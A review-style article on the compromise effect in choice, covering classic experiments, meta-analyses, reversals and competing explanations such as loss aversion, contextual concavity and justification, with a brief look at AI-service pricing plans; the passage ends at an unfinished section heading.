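# The Compromise Effect: How the Range of Options Offered, Including by AI Assistants, Shifts Choice Toward the Middle

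## What is the compromise effect, and how is it measured?

Suppose an adviser offers a client a cautious, a moderate and a bold plan for the same savings. People choosing from a range like this tend to avoid the two extremes, so whoever sets the extremes influences which plan the client takes. The same plan can seem sensible when it is offered between a more cautious one and a bolder one, but rash when it is the boldest of the three.

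The *compromise effect* is the tendency of an option to gain share relative to its rivals when the set of options makes it the middle one. An option's share is the percentage of choosers who take it. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, predicted the effect and named it. He had a clue from an earlier experiment by Joel Huber and Christopher Puto, whose participants said afterwards that one option had felt like the "safe", "compromise" choice. The broader term is *extremeness aversion*, the tendency to find an option less attractive when it lies at an end of the set. When people avoid only one end of the range, the pattern is called *polarization*.

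The *composer* is the person, firm or AI system that decides which options to show. The *full range* is every reasonable option along the spectrum, and the *offered range* is the part that the options shown cover. For savings, the full range might run from nothing in shares to everything in shares. If an adviser shows plans with 20%, 40% and 60% in shares, the 40% plan is in the middle, but if the adviser shows 40%, 60% and 80%, the same plan is the most cautious of the three. *Range framing* means setting the ends of the offered range so that a particular option falls in the middle. The *target option* is the one the composer wants people to choose or, in an experiment, the one whose share the researcher is studying.

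### Adding an extreme: the cameras

Experimenters use two designs, both of which offer different sets of options to different groups of people and compare the share choosing each option. One design adds an extreme option to a pair, which turns one member of the pair into the middle option. The other shifts a set of three along the spectrum, so that the same option is at the top of the range for one group, in the middle for another and at the bottom for a third. In both designs, the options must involve a real trade-off, so that being better on one attribute means being worse on another. If one option were plainly worse than its neighbour, a different effect (the attraction effect, described below) would also influence choices.

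Simonson and Tversky, in *Choice in Context* (1992), tested how adding a more expensive third camera changed choices between two 35mm Minolta cameras. University students answered a questionnaire in class, with prices, pictures and descriptions taken from a retail catalogue. One group of 106 chose between the X-370 at $169.99 and the Maxxum 3000i at $239.99, and split 50/50. Another group of 115 could also choose the Maxxum 7000i at $469.99, and 22% chose the cheapest camera, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive.

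The usual way to read such a result is through the *relative share*, which is the share of one option divided by the combined share of that option and one named rival. For the middle camera against the cheapest, in the set of three, that gives

$$\frac{57}{57 + 22} = 72\%$$

Of the people who chose one of the two original cameras, 72% chose the more expensive one when a third camera was offered, compared with 50% when it was not. This 22-point rise has a standard error of 6.8 points (t = 3.2), so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Simonson and Tversky got the same result when participants looked through five cameras, including these three, before choosing, so the third camera probably did not cause the shift by teaching people what was on the market.

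### Sliding the set: the calculators

Simonson's calculator study shows why it helps to measure relative share instead of just whether more people choose an option when it is in the middle. He asked 372 students in marketing courses to choose among $12 calculators that differed in the number of functions and in the chance of needing a repair within two years. He printed the market-wide range of both attributes next to the options. Each student saw one of three sets.

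| Calculator | Chance of repair | Set 1 (n = 124) | Set 2 (n = 126) | Set 3 (n = 121) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 functions | 1% | 5% | | |
| 16 functions | 3% | 48% | 26% | |
| 24 functions | 5% | 47% | 45% | 36% |
| 32 functions | 7% | | 29% | 40% |
| 40 functions | 9% | | | 24% |

The 24-function model is at the top of the range in set 1, in the middle in set 2 and at the bottom in set 3. Its raw shares in the three sets are 47%, 45% and 36%, respectively. Its share fell by two points when it moved from the top of the range to the middle, so the raw shares show no compromise effect.

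The third option also changed, which complicates the comparison. In set 1 it was the 8-function calculator, which hardly anyone chose, so the other two models split nearly all the students. In set 2 it was the 32-function model, which 29% of students chose. Comparing the 24-function model with one rival at a time removes most of this problem. Its share relative to the 16-function model was 49% when it was at the top of the range (47 out of 95) and 63% when it was in the middle (45 out of 71). Its share relative to the 32-function model was 61% in the middle and 47% at the bottom. Simonson and Tversky found both shifts significant at the 5% level, though only just (t = 2.0). They found the same pattern, with slightly larger shifts, for portable grills that traded cooking area against weight.

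Raw share can also overstate the effect. The 16-function model's share fell 22 points, from 48% in the middle of set 1 to 26% at the bottom of set 2, but its relative share against the 24-function model fell only 14 points, from 51% to 37%. The rest of the drop presumably comes from the 32-function calculator being a much stronger competitor than the 8-function one. Across 11 options in five product categories, Simonson reports that an option's share was 17.5 points larger on average when it was in the middle, with nine of the 11 differences significant. Because these are raw shares, the average combines the effect of being in the middle with the effect of changes in the competition.

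Simonson also ran a version in which the added extreme option was listed but unavailable, so raw and relative share were the same. Students chose between two calculator batteries, one that lasted 12 hours with a 2% risk of corrosion and one that lasted 14 hours with a 4% risk. With only these two listed, 57% chose the 12-hour battery. When the page also listed an unavailable 10-hour battery with no corrosion risk, the 12-hour battery became the middle option and its share rose to 66%. When the unavailable battery instead lasted 16 hours with a 6% risk, the 14-hour battery became the middle option and the 12-hour battery's share was 40%. The increase from 57% to 66% is weak by itself (t = 1.5), but the 26-point difference between the two conditions with an unavailable battery is large (t = 4.3).

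The strength of the compromise effect depends on how it is measured. Cai and Pleskac, in *Where are the context effects?*, pooled 23 papers with 29,538 observations and found that the effect is robust in relative share but weak in raw share. Some theorists also use a stricter definition. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) defines the effect as the middle option becoming the most chosen of the three. An option whose relative share rises from 20% to 40% shows a compromise effect under Simonson and Tversky's definition, but it could still be the least chosen of the three and so not meet the stricter one.

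### Which rule of rational choice does it break?

The standard economic account of choice is *value maximization*. As Tversky and Simonson state it in their later *Context-Dependent Preferences*, each option has a fixed value for a person, who chooses the option with the highest value. If a person prefers the cheap camera to the middle one, adding a third camera cannot reverse that preference. The person will either still choose the cheap camera or switch to the new one.

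It follows that adding an option can never raise the share of an existing option. This condition is called *regularity*, and most mathematical models of choice satisfy it. The middle camera's raw share rose from 50% to 57%, an apparent violation. But with groups of 106 and 115 people, that difference is about one standard error, so it is no real evidence against regularity.

Relative share is a subtler matter, because it can change even if everyone maximizes value. Tastes differ, and a new option may attract more of one camera's buyers than of the other's. What value maximization restricts is the direction. Simonson and Tversky call the restriction the *betweenness inequality*. Let y lie between x and z on every relevant attribute. Write P(y;x) for the share of y when only x and y are on offer, and P_z(y;x) for its relative share against x once z has joined them. Then

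$$P_z(y;x) \le P(y;x)$$

and the same holds with x and z swapped. In words, a new extreme should hurt its neighbour at least as much, in proportion, as it hurts the option at the far end.

The people who move to a $469.99 camera should mostly be those who were already willing to pay extra for the middle one. If all of the 21% had come from that group, the shares would have been 50/29/21 and the middle camera's relative share would have dropped to 37%. If the most expensive camera had drawn equally from both groups, the relative share would have stayed at 50%. If everyone maximized value, the relative share could rise above 50% only if the most expensive camera won over a larger fraction of the cheapest camera's buyers than of the middle camera's. The buyers it won from the cheapest camera would have to rank the most expensive camera first, the cheapest second and the middle one last. Some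 people may well have such tastes, which is why Simonson and Tversky say the inequality follows only "under very plausible conditions". But a great many people would need to have them for the relative share to reach 72%.

So the compromise effect violates the betweenness inequality but need not violate regularity. *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice* (2026) shows that a mixture of simpler choice rules, weighted by ordinary probabilities, can represent a compromise effect among three cameras, while the attraction effect, which does violate regularity, requires a mixture with negative weights.

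### Polarization: the cassette players

In a strict compromise effect, the middle option gains against both extremes. *Extremeness Aversion and Attribute Balance Effects in Choice* (2004) describes the middle option as more attractive in the set of three than in either pair that includes it, whereas under polarization it is more attractive than in only one of those pairs. Testing for this requires more than one pair. Simonson and Tversky's test with AM/FM cassette players used all three possible pairs and the full set, with 51 to 58 people in each group.

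| Cassette player | Price | Cheapest and middle | Middle and top | Cheapest and top | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerson | $39.99 | 45% | | 51% | 9% |
| Sony, mid-line | $64.99 | 55% | 40% | | 48% |
| Sony, top | $149.99 | | 60% | 49% | 43% |

When all three players were offered, people avoided the one with the lowest quality but not the one with the highest price. The Emerson did respectably against either Sony alone, but only 9% of people chose it when both Sonys were available. The middle Sony's share relative to the Emerson rose from 55% to 84% (t = 3.2), while its share relative to the top Sony rose from 40% to 53%, which is not a significant change (t = 1.4). The Emerson and the top Sony had been equally popular when offered as a pair, but with all three available, nearly five people chose the top Sony for each one who chose the Emerson.

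With fewer than 60 people in a group, though, a real gain of 13 points against the top model could easily miss significance, so the cassette players may show a lopsided compromise effect instead of a purely one-sided one. Dental insurance is a clearer case of a one-sided effect. When people chose between a plan covering 50% of costs for $130 a year and one covering 90% for $240, 57% chose the cheaper plan. Simonson and Tversky then added a plan with 67% coverage, priced at $165, $180 or $195 for different groups. The cheapest plan's share dropped to 28%, 31% and 33%, and the 90% plan's share rose from 43% to 47%, 45% and 55%. Adding the middle plan mainly helped the 90% plan, and at $195 only 12% chose the middle plan.

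Simonson and Tversky explain extremeness aversion in general by loss aversion, the tendency to weigh drawbacks more heavily than equal advantages. They suggest that in cases of polarization it applies to quality and hardly at all to price, though they have no definite answer as to why. The same kind of product can show different patterns in different tests, and they list a second camera test, with an $84.99 compact among the models, as polarization in favour of quality. Where the compromise effect holds, a firm can sell more of an option by adding one beyond it, while where polarization favours quality, it can sell more of the top option by adding one below.

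### Three effects that are easy to confuse with it

The *attraction effect*, or decoy effect, occurs when an option gains share because another is added that is clearly worse than it but not clearly worse than its rival. Huber, Payne and Puto first demonstrated it in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982). In Simonson's beer example, students chose between a $1.90 six-pack rated 65 for quality and a $2.80 six-pack rated 75, and 31% took the cheaper one. When the choices also included a $2.20 pack rated 65, which cost more than the cheapest for the same quality, 43% took the $1.90 pack. When the extra pack instead cost $3.10 and was rated 75, making it clearly worse than the $2.80 pack, 19% took the $1.90 pack. The $1.90 pack gained share because it was obviously better than the $2.20 pack, even though it was never the middle option. In the compromise effect, the added extreme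 is a serious option that attracts buyers of its own, so raw share is a poorer guide there.

The compromise and attraction effects are often hard to separate in real menus. In one of Simonson and Tversky's tests, the added microwave oven was the largest of three and also a bad deal, at 10% off when the other two were 35% off. The share of people choosing the next-largest oven rose from 43% to 60%. Simonson and Tversky classify this as attraction, but that oven had also become the middle option in size and price.

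The *similarity effect* works against the compromise effect. A new option tends to take most of its buyers from the option it most resembles, and an added extreme resembles the middle option more than the opposite extreme. By that logic, the middle camera should have lost share relative to the cheapest one. An experiment therefore measures the net result of the two effects. Simonson tried to keep the similarity effect small by placing the added television and the added apartment some distance from the original pair. The $299 television had a 48% share when it was the middle option and 23% when it was not.

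*DeepHalo* (2026), which presents a neural-network model of choice, describes all three effects in one notation. Let $v_j(\{k\})$ be the change in option j's appeal when option k is present. The attraction effect is a positive change when k is clearly worse than j, and the similarity effect is a negative change when k closely resembles j. The compromise effect, $v_j(\{k,l\}) > 0$, is the extra appeal j has only when k and l are both present as extremes on either side of it.

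A *preference for the middle position* on a page or shelf is a separate effect, because it doesn't require options that lie along a spectrum. *The Psychologist*, published by the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment by Rodway's team in which people chose their favourite from five identical pairs of white socks pinned in a vertical column on cardboard, and favoured the middle pair. Researchers disagree about the cause. Atalay, Bodur and Rasolofoarison (2012), in *Shining in the center*, tracked eye movements and found that centrally placed brands got more attention, and that the growing focus on the central brand just before the decision was the part associated with choosing it. The experiments in *Position-based beliefs* instead support the explanation that people infer the option in the centre must be popular.

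The middle of the range is easy to confuse with the middle of the page, since it is natural to print three options in order. The sample problem in Simonson's paper lists the 16-, 24- and 32-function calculators from left to right, so the middle calculator is also in the middle column. An experimenter can separate the two effects by shuffling the order. If the moderate option still gains when it comes first or last on the page, the gain is due to its place in the range. If the gain moves to whichever option is in the centre, it is due to the layout.

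## How large is the effect, and does it replicate?

The camera and calculator results come from the papers that made the compromise effect famous, so they may overstate its size. A meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many experiments, gives a better estimate. In *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion*, Neumann, Böckenholt and Sinha (2016) pooled 142 experimental observations and concluded that the effect is robust, with people choosing middle options significantly more often than other options. They also found that its strength depends heavily on the experiment's setup, varying by up to three times the average.

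Extremeness aversion was less likely when the options traded price against quality, the products were nondurable, or researchers compared a pair with a set of three. It was more likely when the options differed on more dimensions, some attributes were not numerical, the added option extended the range at the high-quality end, or people bought the product more for use than for pleasure. The camera test had two features that make the effect less likely (a price-quality trade-off, and a pair compared with a set of three) and one that makes it more likely (a new top model).

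An earlier, smaller analysis by the same team, *The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect* (Neumann, Sinha and Böckenholt, 2011), pooled 83 comparisons from 13 studies. On average, an option gained both raw and relative share when it became the middle one. Adding a high-quality product took more share from the opposite extreme than adding a low-quality product did, which fits the polarization in favour of quality that Simonson and Tversky found with cassette players.

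The team found no significant difference in effect size between undergraduates and other participants, or between experiments that showed each person one set of options and those that showed each person several. Sample size made no significant difference either. This is mildly reassuring, because when journals publish mainly significant results, small studies tend to report inflated effects, as they need a large effect to reach significance. But 13 studies may be too few to detect such a pattern.

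Both averages describe only the kinds of options researchers have tested. Cai and Pleskac point out that nearly all experiments on context effects (shifts in choice that depend on which other options are present) use one specific arrangement of attributes. The leading mathematical models of choice make very different predictions about other arrangements, so the averages may not apply to them.

### Which measures inflate the effect, and which shrink it

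Researchers have used three measures of extremeness aversion: the change in an option's raw share, the shift in its relative share, and the proportion of people who choose the middle option in a set of three. Neumann, Böckenholt and Sinha found that these measures can give quite different effect sizes and even contradictory conclusions about which conditions strengthen the effect. Simonson and Tversky's middle camera and Simonson's 24-function calculator illustrate how the measures can differ.

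| Measure | Middle camera, after a dearer one joined the pair | 24-function calculator, moved from the top of the range to the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Change in raw share | +7 points | −2 points |
| Change in relative share | +22 points | +14 points |
| Share when in the middle | 57% | 45% |

When a third option joins a pair, the effect looks smaller in raw share because the new option takes some buyers from both of the others. This is probably why the 2011 analysis found that gains in raw share were more likely when researchers compared two sets of three. Relative share leaves out the new option's buyers, so it gives larger numbers. In the pair, the odds of choosing the middle camera were even. In the set of three, the odds of choosing it over the cheapest were 57 to 22, or about 2.6 to 1, but the odds of choosing it over both other cameras were 57 to 43, or about 1.3 to 1.

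The proportion choosing the middle option is the easiest measure to collect, because it needs no comparison group, but it is also the easiest to misread. With three options, random choice would give each one 33%, but the middle option could get 45% or 57% even without a pull toward the middle, because it is a good product or one of the extremes is a poor one. The 16-function calculator got 48% as the middle of its set mainly because so few people chose the 8-function model, and it barely beat the 24-function model.

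### Realistic products: a dispute mostly about a different effect

In 2014 two teams reported that context effects disappear when products look the way they do in shops. Both teams studied the attraction effect, so their failures to replicate it provide little direct evidence about the compromise effect.

Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 19 studies with 68 to 681 people each. In every study, people could judge at least one attribute without a number, for example by tasting Kool-Aid or looking at photographs of a flat's view. The researchers then added an inferior version of one option, such as diluted Kool-Aid, which should have made the better version more popular. They found no attraction effect in any of the studies, and the largest gain was 5 points. The largest significant change was a drop in a spring water's share from 70% to 52% when the choices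 also included "Duck Fart Spring Water".

They then tested the role of numbers with a choice between a 73% chance of winning $197 and a 28% chance of winning $516. When they printed the probabilities as percentages, adding a slightly worse version of the risky gamble raised the risky gamble's share from 14% to 28%. When they showed the probabilities as the shaded part of a wheel, its share was 24% without the extra gamble and 26% with it. A second study with different gambles and 791 people showed the same pattern (21% to 37% with numbers, 34% to 35% with wheels).

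*Context effects in consumer decision-making* (Lang, 2026) reviews this dispute. Yang and Lynn, the other team, also found the attraction effect mainly when numbers described the options, and much less with pictures or words. Huber and colleagues and Simonson replied that the effect can't occur unless people notice that the added option is worse than its neighbour, and that a repellent addition, such as a rotten apple among fruit, is not a fair test. Lang adds that neither team made people pay for their choices, so their studies were realistic in one respect and unrealistic in others. By the same reasoning, an effect found in an artificial study may not occur in shops.

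The compromise effect requires people to see that the options form a range, which they can do from pictures or words as well as numbers. It doesn't require an option that is clearly worse than another. The available evidence points the opposite way from the 2014 findings. Neumann, Böckenholt and Sinha found extremeness aversion more likely when attributes were not numeric, and Lang cites a 2017 experiment by Kim that found a larger compromise effect with graphs than with numbers. Evidence from people spending their own money gives better grounds for doubting the compromise effect in real markets.

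### Real payment

Lang examined 460 tests of 15 context effects, published in 30 leading marketing journals between 1982 and September 2025, and recorded how closely each resembled a real purchase. The compromise effect accounts for 134 of the tests. Only 17 of these (13%) included a condition in which people paid for and received the option they chose. Only 22 let people buy nothing, and two took place in a real shop or similar setting.

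The compromise effect seems to be weaker when people pay for what they choose or can decline to buy. In two papers, Müller and colleagues found a smaller effect when people paid than when they chose hypothetically, though a 2022 study by Guo found no clear difference. Dhar and Simonson (2003) found a smaller effect when people could decline to buy. Someone torn between two extremes can either take the middle option or walk away, and an experiment that forces a choice rules out walking away. Lang's review counts tests instead of averaging their results, so it gives the direction of these differences but not their size.

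Lang still rates the compromise effect's practical relevance as high, because researchers have found it at least once each with real payment, with the option to buy nothing, and with products chosen to suit the participants. That is a low standard for an effect tested 134 times. Polarization does not meet even this standard, since Lang found only three tests of it, all in one article, and none had any of these features.

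The number of options also affects choice. *Seemingly More Extreme* reports nine studies with 9,671 participants, in which people chose objectively more extreme options from larger sets than from smaller ones. Some of the choices had real consequences. A larger set is more likely to contain several options near each end, so the one at the very end seems less extreme. An adviser who offers two bold plans instead of one may therefore make the bolder plan easier to accept.

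### When the effect reverses

In some experiments the middle option loses share. In *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice*, Liu and Trueblood asked online workers to choose among small jobs that involved counting the circles or squares on a series of screens. The jobs required a trade-off between fewer screens and fewer shapes per screen. One set of three offered 12 shapes on each of four screens, 16 on each of three, or 24 on each of two. In some rounds people had to do the job they chose, and they earned a bonus for accuracy. After excluding the least accurate fifth, the researchers analysed 159 people in the first experiment.

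One study tracked how often people chose each of two jobs, a longer, easier one and a shorter, harder one. Adding an even longer job put the first in the middle, and adding an even shorter job put the second in the middle. People chose each job less often when it was in the middle, the reverse of the compromise effect. Among people who began with rounds in which they did the jobs they chose, 17% took the longer job when it was in the middle and 29% when it was at the end, while 20% took the shorter job when it was in the middle and 56% when it was at the end. Counting only those who chose one of these two jobs, the longer job's share was 23% when it was in the middle and 59% when it was at the end, so the reversal also holds for relative share.

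Most people wanted as few screens as possible, and the job with the fewest screens was the most popular in nearly every round. When an even shorter job was offered, it drew people away from the job next to it. This looks like the similarity effect overpowering the compromise effect, but Liu and Trueblood's simulations suggest other possible causes, including imprecise mental representations of the options.

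In the first experiment, being in the middle lowered a job's raw share by 11 to 39 points. In the second, which the researchers preregistered (publicly committing to their plan in advance), it lowered the share by 15 to 40 points. People's experience of doing the jobs did not shrink the reversal. A third experiment, also preregistered, used descriptions of consumer goods and gambles, and Liu and Trueblood concluded that the reversal was quite robust.

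Cataldo and Cohen (2019) had already reversed the compromise effect by changing how the page displayed the options. According to Lang's review, they found a stronger compromise effect when the display grouped information by attribute than when it grouped it by option. Grouping by attribute makes it easier to see that one option lies between two others, but it isn't enough by itself to produce the effect, which still reversed in Liu and Trueblood's second experiment, where information was grouped by attribute. Spektor and colleagues (2019) also found reversals when people learned about gambles by repeatedly sampling their payouts instead of reading a description.

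The compromise effect is most likely when people can easily compare the options, have no strong preference for one end, and have to choose something. It is least likely when most people already know which attribute matters most to them.

### Plans for AI services

A recent but flawed test used pricing plans for an AI assistant. In *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms*, Rosendo-Rios and Shukla (2026) asked roughly 300 Americans to imagine that ChatGPT was introducing new plans. Offered only a limited free plan and a $20-a-month subscription, 66% chose the free plan and 34% the subscription. When the researchers added a free plan with advertisements, 70% chose it, 18% chose the limited free plan and 12% the subscription. Even among people who already paid for an AI service, 55% chose the plan with advertisements.

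The experiment can't show a compromise effect, although Rosendo-Rios and Shukla interpret the result as one. They added the middle plan itself and never offered it at the end of a range, so we can't tell how much of its popularity came from its position. It was also a very good deal, because it was free and came with the latest model and full capabilities, while the other free plan had an older model and limited capabilities. The subscription's share relative to the limited free plan was 34% before the new plan was added and 39% after, so the new plan seems to have drawn from both in roughly equal proportion.

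Their second study added a $10 plan with fewer advertisements, which gave the range two middle options. The free plan with advertisements was again the most popular, at 30%. Only 11% preferred the $10 plan, fewer than chose either extreme, and people also rated it the least desirable. Being in the middle did not make a plan with both a monthly fee and advertisements popular. All of these choices were hypothetical.

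### What size to expect

When people with no strong preference for either extreme make a hypothetical choice among three reasonable options, a reasonable estimate of the shift in relative share is about 10 to 20 points. This range is a judgement, not a pooled estimate. The statistically clear shifts in the original tests ran from 14 to 29 points, but famous demonstrations tend to be larger than typical ones. The shift is probably smaller when people spend their own money and can decline to buy, and it can be zero or negative when most people want one of the extremes.

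A moderate shift toward the middle option can matter even if that option's raw share hardly changes. Suppose 100 clients would split evenly between a cautious and a moderate savings plan, and an adviser adds a bold plan that 20 of them choose. If the bold plan drew equally from the other two, each would keep 40 clients. If the moderate plan's relative share instead rises by 15 points, from 50% to 65% of the remaining 80 clients, 52 choose it and 28 choose the cautious plan. The moderate plan has only two more clients than before, but 12 people have a riskier plan than they would have if the bold plan had drawn equally from both.

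## Why would people avoid the ends of a range?

Someone who chooses the middle of three cameras may feel the drawbacks of the other two more sharply than their advantages, may want a choice that is easy to defend, or may be following a habit. Researchers have proposed each of these as an explanation of the compromise effect. In all three, the set of options changes how people value or defend each option. A separate explanation is that people learn from the range what is normal or suitable, which none of these three requires.

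### Counting drawbacks double

Simonson and Tversky argue that people avoid the ends of a range because of loss aversion. For example, three options might score (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0) on two attributes, where higher is better. Someone who just added the scores would have no preference, since each option totals 2. Suppose instead that people compare each option with every other option on offer and count each disadvantage double.

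Compared with (0, 2), the option (1, 1) is one point better on the first attribute and one point worse on the second, which comes to 1 − 2 = −1. Seen from the other side, (0, 2) also comes to −1, so the pair ties. The two ends compared with each other both come to 2 − 4 = −2, which is another tie. But when all three are on offer, each option's comparisons add up:

| Option | Against (0, 2) | Against (1, 1) | Against (2, 0) | Total |
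|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| (1, 1) | −1 | | −1 | −2 |
| (2, 0) | −2 | −1 | | −3 |

The middle option has the advantage because it is close to both ends. Each end is also compared with the opposite end, where a two-point advantage doesn't make up for a two-point disadvantage. If disadvantages count λ times as much as advantages, the middle option leads by λ − 1, so the lead disappears when people weigh the two equally. If the options are twice as far apart, the lead doubles.

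The same arithmetic can produce polarization. Suppose the first attribute is quality, the second is a low price, and only disadvantages on quality are doubled. The cheap option then trails the middle one by 1 point when only those two are offered, and by 2 points when all three are. The middle option trails the top one by 1 point whether or not the cheap one is offered. So adding a top model helps the middle option against the cheap one, but adding a cheap model doesn't help it against the top one. This is roughly what happened with the cassette players.

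### Diminishing returns within the set

A compromise effect requires some departure from simple adding-up. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* shows this for a model in which people attend to each attribute to some degree and add up the options' ranks. Suppose there are three options, and the best on each attribute gets 2 points, the next 1 and the worst 0. If the two attributes have weights w and 1 − w, the middle option always gets 1 point, while the ends get 2w and 2(1 − w). One of the ends always gets at least 1 point, so the middle option can tie but never win outright.

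Loss aversion is one way out, and diminishing returns are another. Kivetz, Netzer and Srinivasan (2004), in *Extending Compromise Effect Models to Complex Buying Situations and Other Context Effects*, describe a model they call *contextual concavity*. People measure each attribute from the lowest value in the set, and each further step above that value adds less than the one before. Taking square roots is a simple way to show this:

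$$V = \sqrt{a - a_{\min}} + \sqrt{b - b_{\min}}$$

Here a and b are an option's scores, and the two minimums are the lowest scores on offer. If only (0, 2) and (1, 1) are available, the minimums are 0 and 1, and both options total 1. If (2, 0) is also available, both minimums are 0. The middle option then totals 1 + 1 = 2, while each end totals √2, or about 1.41, because two moderate gains count for more than one large one.

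If returns diminish only for low prices, the cheap option scores 1.41 and the other two each score 2, which is polarization in favour of quality. Kivetz and colleagues found a milder version of this in a test with loudspeakers. It appeared in their loss-aversion model as stronger loss aversion for power than for price, and in their concavity model as more sharply diminishing returns for price. They see polarization and a symmetric compromise effect as two ends of a continuum, and expect most real choices to fall in between.

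Both models predicted choices better than value maximization did, but Kivetz and colleagues concluded that the models are theoretically and empirically equivalent, so we can't use data on shares to determine which is right. They also found that models with a single reference point did better than "tournament" models, which compare every option with every other, as the table above does. This is evidence against the table as a literal description of what people do, but not against loss aversion. Simonson suggested a simpler version in which people start from the middle option. Moving to either end then gains one point and loses one, so the move isn't worth making if the loss counts double.

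Kivetz and colleagues call their models "as-if" models, meant to predict choices, not to describe how people make them. A good fit is therefore weak evidence of what buyers are thinking, and studies of the reasons people give are more useful for that.

### A choice that is easy to defend

Simonson argued that when people don't know how much each attribute matters to them, and weighing the attributes doesn't settle the choice, they take the option with the best reasons behind it. One reason to choose the middle option is that it combines both attributes. It is also the safest choice when someone whose tastes the chooser doesn't know will judge the decision, because it can never be as far from what the judge prefers as the wrong end would be. Simonson acknowledged that a middle option isn't the best on any attribute, but he still expected it to be the easiest to defend. He therefore expected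 the effect to be stronger among people who might have to justify their choice.

A pilot study with 147 marketing students supported him. He told some students that the class would evaluate their choices and might ask for justification, and promised the others complete confidentiality. Both groups showed a compromise effect, but it was significantly stronger in the group that expected to be evaluated (t = 2.19).

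The main study, in which the 372 students chose among the calculators, did not confirm this. Students in the justification group put their names on the questionnaire and were told that a booklet would list everyone's choices by surname. Being in the middle raised an option's share by only 2.6 percentage points more in this group than in the confidential one. In Simonson's statistical model, being in the middle multiplied the odds of choosing an option by about 1.9, which would turn an even split into roughly 65–35. Expecting to justify the choice multiplied those odds by a further 1.05, but the margin of error ran from a slight weakening to an increase of about 30%. The attraction effect, by contrast, was significantly stronger in the justification group.

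One possible reason for the null overall result is that the warning didn't work very well. On a scale from 0 to 10, the students who received it rated their chance of having to justify their choices at 4.2 on average, against 2.2 for the others. The gap was wider at Simonson's own university than at the other two, and the justification effect was significant among his own students. But he looked at this group separately only after he knew the overall result was null, so the finding is more a reason for further research than a confirmation.

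Simonson then asked 100 psychology students to predict how a class would react to particular choices. They thought that people who took the middle option were less likely to be criticised (t = −4.0), but not that the choice was easier to justify. When asked whom they would criticise more, 65 picked someone who tends to avoid middle options and 35 picked someone who tends to choose them. They called middle options safe, but also described people who choose them as "wishy washy" and "settling for mediocrity". These results suggest a narrower explanation than the one Simonson began with. People may take the middle option because they expect less criticism for it, even though they can't argue for it especially well. In *The feeling of preference*, Sela and Simonson (2025) make the related conjecture that choosing the middle often feels like hedging or having no strong preference, while bolder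 choices feel like knowing what one wants.

Simonson had 23 graduate students think aloud while choosing, and dropped two who kept falling silent. When students chose the middle option, 71% of the transcripts were longer than the median, compared with 32% when they chose an end. Students who chose the middle also more often said the decision was hard and considered both the pros and cons of their choice. Most of them explained their choice by the option's position, with remarks such as "I'll take the middle alternative".

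This evidence rules out one simple explanation, that people choose the middle to avoid thinking hard. It is weaker evidence for the reason-based account, because loss aversion would also make the choice hard for someone who finds the options nearly equal, and people may come up with the reasons they say aloud after they have formed a preference.

Groups can end up in the middle without any of this. Kivetz and colleagues imagine a marketing chief who wants the most sophisticated software and a finance chief who wants the cheapest. The two may well settle on something in between, even if neither would have chosen it alone.

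### Evenly rated options

*Extremeness Aversion and Attribute Balance Effects in Choice* challenges the assumption, shared by loss aversion, concavity and Simonson's argument, that the middle option is the compromise. Alexander Chernev argued that when both attributes use the same scale, people also compare an option's two ratings with each other. An option rated 60 on both attributes then looks like the compromise, even if the other options are rated 70 and 50, and 80 and 40, which puts it at the end of the range.

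In his first experiment, 360 students chose among cordless phones, wines and sunscreens. All the options within a category had the same price. The table shows the percentage who chose each option in the five sets of three.

| Position of the evenly rated option | One end | Middle | Other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the right-hand end | 23% | 17% | 60% |
| In the middle | 21% | 59% | 21% |
| At the left-hand end | 57% | 26% | 17% |
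| Not in the set | 21% | 44% | 35% |
| Not in the set | 34% | 45% | 21% |

Between 57% and 60% of people chose the evenly rated option, wherever it was in the range. About 44% chose the middle option when no option was evenly rated, but only 21% did when there was an evenly rated option at the end. Adding a third option to a pair raised the middle option's relative share by 6 percentage points when no option was evenly rated, and lowered it by 12 points when the added option was evenly rated.

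A simpler explanation is that each extra rating point is worth a little less than the one before, which would make an option rated 60 and 60 better than one rated 70 and 50, whatever else is on offer. In pairs, 65% did choose the evenly rated option. But in a second experiment, Chernev asked 281 students which option was the "safe" or "compromise" one. When the evenly rated option was at the end of the range, 66% named it and 20% named the option in the middle. One student explained that "because it's 50-50, you can't go wrong".

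Chernev also asked some students which option was easiest to justify. When no option was evenly rated, 57% named the middle one, compared with the third expected from guessing. Simonson had found no such advantage, but he had adjusted for how appealing each option was on its own, while Chernev's figure is unadjusted.

Attribute balance can't explain the classic results, because a price of $240 can't equal a level of camera quality. It matters when whoever presents the options scores every attribute on one scale, as comparison sites do with stars or marks out of 100. They can then make a target option look moderate by giving it the same score on each attribute, instead of placing it between two others.

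### Habit

In *Preference-Construction Habits*, Simonson, Sela and Sood (2017) propose that some people avoid extremes out of habit. They argue that the habit is partly heritable, begins in childhood, and varies with age and traits such as a general preference for moderation.

*Consumers Habitually Seek the Middle Ground*, in UCLA Anderson Review, summarises two studies of age and the preference for middle options. Aimee Drolet and Reid Hastie asked nearly 200 people aged 18 to 90 to choose baseball tickets, ice cream and binoculars from sets of three. Young adults took the middle option 41% of the time and older people nearly 61% of the time. In a video game with four such choices, children aged 7 to 8 took the middle option twice on average and children aged 8 to 9 took it 2.5 times, compared with the 1.3 expected from random choice.

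These figures show only how many people took the middle option, and older people may just like mid-priced binoculars more than younger people do. The habit account also doesn't explain why people would acquire this habit. Loss aversion and a wish to avoid criticism are both possible reasons.

The habit explanation also fits awkwardly with the think-aloud study, since habits usually reduce thinking and the students who chose the middle option thought for longer. The two are compatible if people use the habit to settle hard choices rather than avoid them. Simonson, Sela and Sood think people can resist the habit, partly because those who notice it in themselves may see it as a weakness.

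### Rectangles: a test without gains or losses

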